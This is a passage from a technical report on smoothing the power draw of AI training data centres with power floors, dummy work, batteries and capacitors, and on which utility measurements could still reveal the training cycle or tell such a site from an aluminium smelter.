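Even at the highest floor setting, a chip's power can still vary by at least 20% of its rating, because the floor cannot go above 90% of rated power and the chip can briefly overshoot to at least 110%. Choukse and colleagues conclude that a 100 MW job could not meet a 10 MW limit with a power floor alone, and they suggest adding dummy work like Firefly's where a utility sets such a strict limit.

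That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a whole 100 MW site. It applies the 20% to the full 100 MW, although GPUs may account for only about half of a site's demand. It also counts overshoots lasting around 50 milliseconds, which, as the same paper notes, server power supplies can usually absorb. If the GPUs were rated at 48 MW in total and varied only between 90% and 100% of that, the swing at the connection point would be about 5 MW.

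The GB200's smoothing feature also wears out, and the chip has a counter that tracks how much of its smoothing life remains. Choukse and colleagues call the expected lifespan reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, while Oracle puts it at one to two years and does not consider the feature a practical long-term solution. Both could be right, since the lifespan depends on how often the feature operates and how much extra energy it uses. Meta chose dummy work for chips that have this feature built in.

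Nvidia's next system, the GB300, deliberately burns extra power mainly when a job ends. According to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, a cap on each chip's power rises gradually when a job starts. If the work stops, a "burner" holds the power constant for a time in case the work resumes, then gradually lowers it. Energy storage in the power supplies handles the rapid swings while the job runs.

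### What the meters would still record

Smoothing shrinks the power swings of the training cycle without changing how often they occur. Gupta and Kekatos point out that if the smoothing is linear and doesn't change over time, the load keeps its original fundamental frequency. Dummy work and power floors are not linear, but they treat each dip in power in much the same way, so any part of the dip they don't fill still recurs once per iteration.

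If the example site raises its low phase from 70 to 90 MW, the swing shrinks from 30 to 10 MW. The spectral line at 1 Hz keeps a ninth of its power, because spectral power depends on the square of the amplitude. The remaining 5.2 MW wave is still over 100 times as large as the ripple from a potline's gas bubbles. A phasor unit or a power-quality monitor's 200-millisecond readings would show it clearly. If a typical arc furnace shared the connection, the contrast score in the earlier estimate would fall from 4.6 to 2.4, and during early melting the furnace's noise would hide the line.

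Even if dummy work raised the load to exactly 100 MW in every gap, it would start a little late. A delay of 5 milliseconds in each one-second cycle would leave a wave of about 0.3 MW at 1 Hz. That is several times a potline's ripple, but other variation at the site could easily hide it.

Interval readings, by contrast, look more like a potline's after smoothing. The site's average rises from 91 to 97 MW, or 97% of its peak, which is within the usual range for smelting. Checkpoint dips almost vanish. If the smoothing holds the site at 90 MW through a 30-second save, a 15-minute reading falls by about 0.2 MW instead of 1.7 MW, well within a potline's normal variation of up to 1%. The higher average would also mislead an inspector who tried to estimate the site's computing from its energy use, since part of that energy now goes into dummy work.

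Long failures stay visible because floors and burners hold power up only for a limited time. Suppose a breakdown removes 27 MW of load for five minutes. Under a 20 MW-a-minute limit, the load takes about 80 seconds to fall and, once the job restarts, another 80 seconds to recover. The extra energy used during the fall equals the energy missing during the recovery, so the total loss is the same as in an abrupt failure. That loss lowers one 15-minute reading by up to 9 MW. If a floor held the power up for the first minute, the reading would still fall by about 7 MW. A longer hold would hide more of the drop, but each minute at 90 MW uses 1.5 MWh without doing useful work.

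Ramp limits also change how a job's start and end appear. The example site would climb to full power in a straight line over five minutes. Phasor data and control-room telemetry would show the slope, and 5-minute readings would show one or two intermediate values. A slope like this shows that the site follows a ramp limit, whatever its computers are doing.

The rules that make operators smooth their load also give the utility better measurements of it. California ISO proposes that phasor units at each large load send readings to the utility in real time. In *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (2026), Zhang and Rose say that ERCOT may need phasor units that report more than 30 times a second and fault recorders with extra triggers to capture oscillations.

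PSEG requires owners to disclose any process that makes demand rise and fall by more than 5% of the site's maximum within ten minutes, including the size, rate, shape and duration of the variation. The example site would have to report its cycle even after smoothing, because its 10 MW swing is 10% of its peak, but a 482 MW site with the same swing would not. Owners must also give 60 days' notice of changes to firmware or computing algorithms that could affect how the site meets the rules, and PSEG can refuse the changes.

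## Smoothing the load with batteries and capacitors

A battery or capacitor can steady a site's demand by storing electricity rather than wasting it, as dummy work and power floors do. It charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies close to the site's average power throughout the cycle.

### The energy in one cycle

Suppose a site's power swings by Δ*P* and each cycle lasts *T* seconds, with a share *ρ* of that time at high power. The average then lies *ρ*Δ*P* above the low level. In the high phase the site needs (1 − *ρ*)Δ*P* more than the average, for *ρT* seconds, so the store has to supply

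*E* = Δ*P* × *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) × *T*.

It recovers the same energy in the low phase. For the example site,

*E* = 30 MW × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 s = 6.3 MJ, or 1.75 kWh.

An ideal storage system would discharge at 9 MW for 0.7 seconds and charge at 21 MW for 0.3 seconds, keeping demand at the connection point steady at 91 MW.

A typical electric car's battery holds over 30 times as much energy as the store needs. The difficulty is that the store's electronics have to handle 21 MW and go through 86,400 cycles a day, moving about 151 MWh into the store and back out. Slower events need much more storage.

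| Event at the example site | Energy the store absorbs to hold demand at 91 MW | Charging power |
|---|---|---|
| One communication phase: 0.3 s at 70 MW | 1.75 kWh | 21 MW |
| Checkpoint dip: 30 s at 40 MW | 425 kWh | 51 MW |
| Halt: 10 min at 40 MW | 8.5 MWh | 51 MW |

Holding demand constant through the halt takes nearly 5,000 times as much storage as smoothing the cycle, but only about 2.4 times the power. Grid rules don't require a site to do this, however. If demand is allowed to fall by 20 MW a minute, it takes about two and a half minutes to go from 91 to 40 MW. The store absorbs 1.1 MWh in that time, however long the halt lasts, and returns it while demand climbs again.

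Even that is over 600 times the energy of one training cycle, and starts and stops are rare compared with cycles. Choukse and colleagues conclude that enough storage to cover starts and stops would cost too much and take up too much rack space for how little it would be used. They would use storage for the training cycle and the chips' own power controls for the ramps, with the two systems sharing data on how full the storage is.

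### Where the store can go

The smallest energy stores are capacitors inside the servers' power supplies. In the GB300, according to NVIDIA, capacitors fill about half the volume of each supply and hold 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a 1 kW drop for 65 milliseconds. If the example site had 50,000 such GPUs, the capacitors would hold 3.25 MJ, about half the energy needed to smooth its one-second cycle. They could remove fast fluctuations completely but only part of the main swing.

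NVIDIA tested the new power supplies in a GB200 rack that was training a language model. The rack's peak demand was 30% lower than with the old supplies, and most of the rapid variation disappeared. The company also points out that a data centre can fit more racks within the same power limit if each rack's demand stays close to its average.

Batteries can also go in the racks. Choukse and colleagues prefer this because racks already convert alternating current to the direct current that a battery uses, and because one battery failing hardly affects the site's total. Spreading the storage out doesn't increase the amount needed, because the racks in a training run all peak together. A shared central store can normally be smaller only when the loads it serves peak at different times.

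Many data centres already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which keep the computers running when the grid fails. Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* that these batteries typically supply power for minutes and are not designed for constant smoothing.

The largest option is a battery for the whole site. Jensen and colleagues object that the owner has to buy it for the expected peak load before all the racks arrive, that the wiring inside the site still carries the full swing, and that one failure could expose the grid to that full swing. These objections are reasonable, although Jensen and colleagues have designed a competing rack unit. A site battery does work with any make of chip, and it is easier to make large enough to cover a halt. A related device, the E-STATCOM, adds supercapacitors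 to the kind of compensator that steel mills use. Shamseldein and colleagues say that it stores a few seconds' worth of energy, which is ample for the training cycle but not enough for a 30-second checkpoint dip.

A battery used for backup should be nearly full, while one used for smoothing needs room to charge. xAI's data centre in Memphis, for example, has a large installation of Tesla's Megapack batteries, but the size of such an installation does not show how much of it the operator reserves for each purpose. Lyu and colleagues cite a presentation on Megapacks at data centres, given to an ERCOT working group in May 2025. It describes a deployment that reduced power variability by 70%, according to the manufacturer.

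### A rack battery tested on the bench

Jensen's group has built and measured a rack unit called EasyRider, which combines a passive filter, a voltage regulator and a lithium iron phosphate battery. When sensors detect a change in the rack's current, analogue electronics immediately send an opposing current to or from the battery. The group avoided software control for this step because a rack's monitoring system can take up to a second to detect a change, by which time a one-second cycle is over. Software only keeps the battery about half full, by adding a tiny correcting current that it updates every five seconds.

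The prototype can supply 10 kW, less than a tenth of a modern AI rack's demand. The group tested it with a laboratory load that replayed Microsoft's production recording, and with power profiles from two old GPUs training a small model. The power the prototype drew never changed by more than 10% of the rating per second.

Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, give the theory behind the prototype. The battery removes variations faster than a cutoff *ω*, and after a sudden change in load the grid's share moves to the new level along an exponential curve. If the load drops by Δ*P*, the steepest rate of change is *ω*Δ*P* and the battery absorbs

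*E* = Δ*P* / *ω*.

The prototype uses *ω* = 0.1 per second. At that setting, a 51 MW drop at the example site would put 142 kWh into the battery, but demand would initially fall at 5.1 MW a second, about 15 times faster than a limit of 20 MW a minute allows. Meeting that limit would take 2.2 MWh, twice what a straight ramp needs, because an exponential curve is steep only at the start. Jensen and colleagues suggest the battery might have to stay between 40% and 60% full to slow its ageing, in which case its total capacity would have to be about 11 MWh. The design therefore solves the fast-cycle problem at its tested setting, but it would need a much larger battery to meet common ramp limits.

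Ramp control can't depend on knowing the job's schedule, because a fault can cut power suddenly. In a recording from H100 chips, scaled up to a 40 MW cluster, a computing fault made power fall at 193.7 MW a second. Dummy work would have to react to such a drop without warning, while the battery responds to it as it does to any other change.

The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt, which would come to $35 million for the example site. Filling the site's gaps with dummy work instead would use an extra 9 MW, which costs about $3 million a year at $40 per megawatt-hour and $8 million at the $100 that Jensen and colleagues assume. The battery would take more than ten years to pay for itself at the lower electricity price and about five at the higher one. A production version should be cheaper, since the group deliberately oversized the prototype's battery.

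In a test on old GPUs, EasyRider used 19% less energy than dummy work did. Much of that saving came from avoiding the extra computation that warms up the chips before a job. A real training run warms them up only once in several weeks, so the percentage saved would probably be smaller.

Cycling the prototype's battery 86,400 times a day causes less wear than one might expect, because each cycle uses less than 1% of its energy capacity. The battery has to be large enough to supply the high power, so it stores far more energy than a cycle needs. An ageing model predicts that it would last about 60 years on one H100 trace and about a decade on a trace with deeper, more frequent swings. Nobody has run the unit for long enough to check, and Jensen and colleagues say that battery lifetime needs further experiments.

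### Site batteries and the problem of delay

A site battery can respond to the load in two ways. A grid-forming battery holds its own voltage wave steady, and when the load rises, extra power flows out of the battery automatically. It needs no measurement of the load, but it shares each change with the grid. If *X*b is the reactance between the battery and the load and *X*g is the reactance between the grid and the load, the battery initially supplies a share of

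*X*g / (*X*g + *X*b).

It supplies half when the reactances are equal. Shamseldein and colleagues put the usual range at 40–60%, and Lyu and colleagues cite the same range from EPC Power, a battery-converter manufacturer. At the example site, this would leave a swing of 12 to 18 MW, still above ERCOT's proposed limit of 10 MW.

A load-following battery measures the load and supplies the opposite of its variation. Shamseldein and colleagues say that this can remove nearly all of the swing if the whole process takes no more than a few milliseconds. When the battery's response arrives *τ* seconds late, a wave of frequency *f* keeps a fraction

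2 |sin(π*fτ*)|

of its size. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, about 6% of a 1 Hz wave remains, and 62% of a 10 Hz wave. Above about 17 Hz the fraction exceeds 1, so the battery makes the variation larger.

Lyu and colleagues, mostly at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, simulated a 300 MW battery that copies the load's alternating current. If the copy lags by 10 milliseconds, more than half a mains cycle, the battery's current is badly out of step with the load's. They therefore added a predictor that shifts the delayed wave forward and estimates how its amplitude is changing. With delays of 9 to 11 milliseconds, the swing in the site's power fell from 375 MW to 47 MW.

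Those two figures are based on one-second averages, which can hide much of a one-second cycle, so the spectrum is a better guide. Variation between 0.1 and 5 Hz fell by 95%, and between 5 and 10 Hz by 68%. From 10 to 30 Hz it grew by 24%, and from 30 to 60 Hz it grew almost tenfold, from a very small base. A delay would produce broadly this pattern, although the predictor probably amplifies the fastest variation further. With another load profile on a weaker grid, the battery also reduced variation from 10 to 30 Hz, but variation from 30 to 60 Hz still grew.

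Pairing a battery with a faster device reduces the response delay. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) simulates a 50 MW data centre with a 30 MW, 7 MWh battery and a 15 MW, 50 kWh supercapacitor bank. The battery responds in about 250 milliseconds and handles the slower part of the variation, while the supercapacitors respond in about 15 milliseconds and handle the rest.

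With fixed rules for dividing the work, the largest remaining swing was 11.5 MW. A neural network that adjusted the commands cut this to about 5 MW, but it received an error-free forecast of the load for the next 0.64 seconds. Real training runs slow down and fail unpredictably, so the 11.5 MW figure may be closer to what an operator could achieve with this equipment. The paper also modelled seven such sites on the north-eastern North American grid. With the neural network in control, the frequency swing at the worst-affected generator fell by 81% in the more detailed version of the model.

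### What the utility's instruments would still record

The table shows estimates of how much of the example site's 1 Hz wave would remain under each kind of control, assuming the storage covers the whole site and never fills up or runs out.

| Smoothing | Amplitude left at 1 Hz |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5 MW |
| Grid-forming battery that compensates for 40–60% | 6.2–9.3 MW |
| Load-following battery, 10 ms late | 1.0 MW |
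| EasyRider's filter at its tested setting | 0.25 MW |

For comparison, the ripple from a potline's gas bubbles is about 0.04 MW. A phasor unit would easily show the wave that a grid-forming battery leaves. The 0.25 MW wave is 0.3% of the site's average power, but a long enough record could still reveal it. Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that takes 20 readings a second, with random noise of about 0.5% of the reading. At 91 MW the noise is 0.46 MW, which is larger than the wave, but it is spread over all frequencies up to 10 Hz. The frequency bin at 1 Hz would contain about 0.0013 MW² of noise and 0.03 MW² from the wave, for a contrast score of about 3.2. Fans, pumps and other equipment that the battery doesn't smooth would add noise and lower the score, though no published measurement shows by how much.

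EasyRider's filter is less effective on slow variations. It would reduce the dips that occurred every 22 seconds in the recording used in its tests to about a third of their original size. A training run with long iterations could therefore remain visible in phasor data, and even in 3-second averages, after the filter had removed almost all of the one-second variation.

Energy storage would barely change the interval readings. Storage that loses 10% of the energy passing through it would raise the example site's average load by about 0.6 MW, compared with 9 MW for dummy work that fills the gaps completely. A battery would therefore distort an inspector's estimate of computing from energy use much less than dummy work would.

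A battery can hide a long halt from the meter only if it has enough spare capacity. With 1 MWh spare, it could hold demand at 91 MW for 71 seconds before the meter recorded the drop. With 8.5 MWh, it could cover a ten-minute halt, but the site would have to use the stored energy afterwards. If it did so over eight hours, demand would be about 1.1 MW below normal, which is close to a potline's ordinary variation of 1%. If breakdowns came tens of times a day, the site would have little time to empty the battery between them.

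### Could the smoothed site pass for a potline?

On a billing meter, an AI training site with a battery could look like an aluminium smelter for weeks at a time, because the battery would remove the checkpoint dips that might have distinguished the two flat loads. Faster instruments would also show good phase balance, little flicker and a variation of well under 1% within seconds at a well-smoothed site, as they do at a potline. The remaining differences come from how each plant works.

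Anode effects raise a potline's load for a few minutes at a time, and a data centre with a smoothed load should not show such rises. A data centre can also stay off for a day and return to full power, which a potline cannot. A battery sized for the training cycle cannot hide a long shutdown or the extra cooling load in hot weather, although that cooling load may be only a few percent at an efficient site.

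A data centre's power supplies and battery converters also produce harmonics in a pattern that depends on their design and filters. A utility with recordings from the former smelter could compare this pattern with that of the potline's rectifiers. A difference would show that the equipment had changed, but not that the computers were training AI.

A disturbance elsewhere on the grid may also reveal a grid-forming battery, because such batteries normally adjust their output as the grid's frequency changes. At a setting called 1% droop, a 1% change in frequency would change the battery's output by its full rated power, so a fall of 0.06 Hz would make a 30 MW battery supply an extra 3 MW. A phasor unit would record the site's demand dropping by that amount almost at once. A potline's rectifiers hold their current constant and would not respond like this unless the smelter had agreed to provide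 a similar service. The response is again evidence of a battery, not of training.

Storage does not make a data centre look more like an arc furnace, which stops repeatedly and loads its phases unequally. Shamseldein and colleagues compare AI training to arc furnaces because both can cause flicker through rapid, repeated changes in power, but smoothing removes most of that similarity. A battery that responded late and amplified variation above 17 Hz would add a small amount of power in the range where furnaces also vary, but the load would still lack the other signs of a furnace.

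### Metering behind the store

Storage hides the training cycle only from a meter on its grid side. Kimpson and colleagues point out that even storage that completely flattens the load would not slow the training, although the operator would pay for the electronics, the wear and the energy lost in each cycle. The operator might have installed the storage anyway to meet the utility's limits, so a battery would not be evidence of concealment.

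They propose putting another meter either between the store and the chips, where the load still swings, or on the store itself, because a battery can cancel a 30 MW swing only by swinging 30 MW in the opposite direction. At the example site, the meter on the store would alternate between 9 MW of discharge and 21 MW of charge once a second. It would show the rhythm more clearly than a meter on the unsmoothed site, because it would exclude the site's constant load. If the two meters shared a clock, adding the store's output to the reading at the connection point would also recover the original load.

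These meters can stay outside the servers when the energy storage serves a whole site or a row of racks. The verifier would have to measure inside the racks if they contain the batteries, and on the chips' side of each power supply if the supplies contain the capacitors. All the racks in a training run follow the same cycle, so the verifier might need to measure only a sample of them to detect it, but it would have to trust that the sample was representative.

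A host utility normally has none of these measurements, and at Hawesville its staff may not enter the data centre to make them. A connection agreement could require a separate meter on a large site battery. The utility would have an ordinary reason to ask for this, because it needs to know how the battery will behave in a disturbance. Access to thousands of power supplies inside the customer's racks would be harder to justify.
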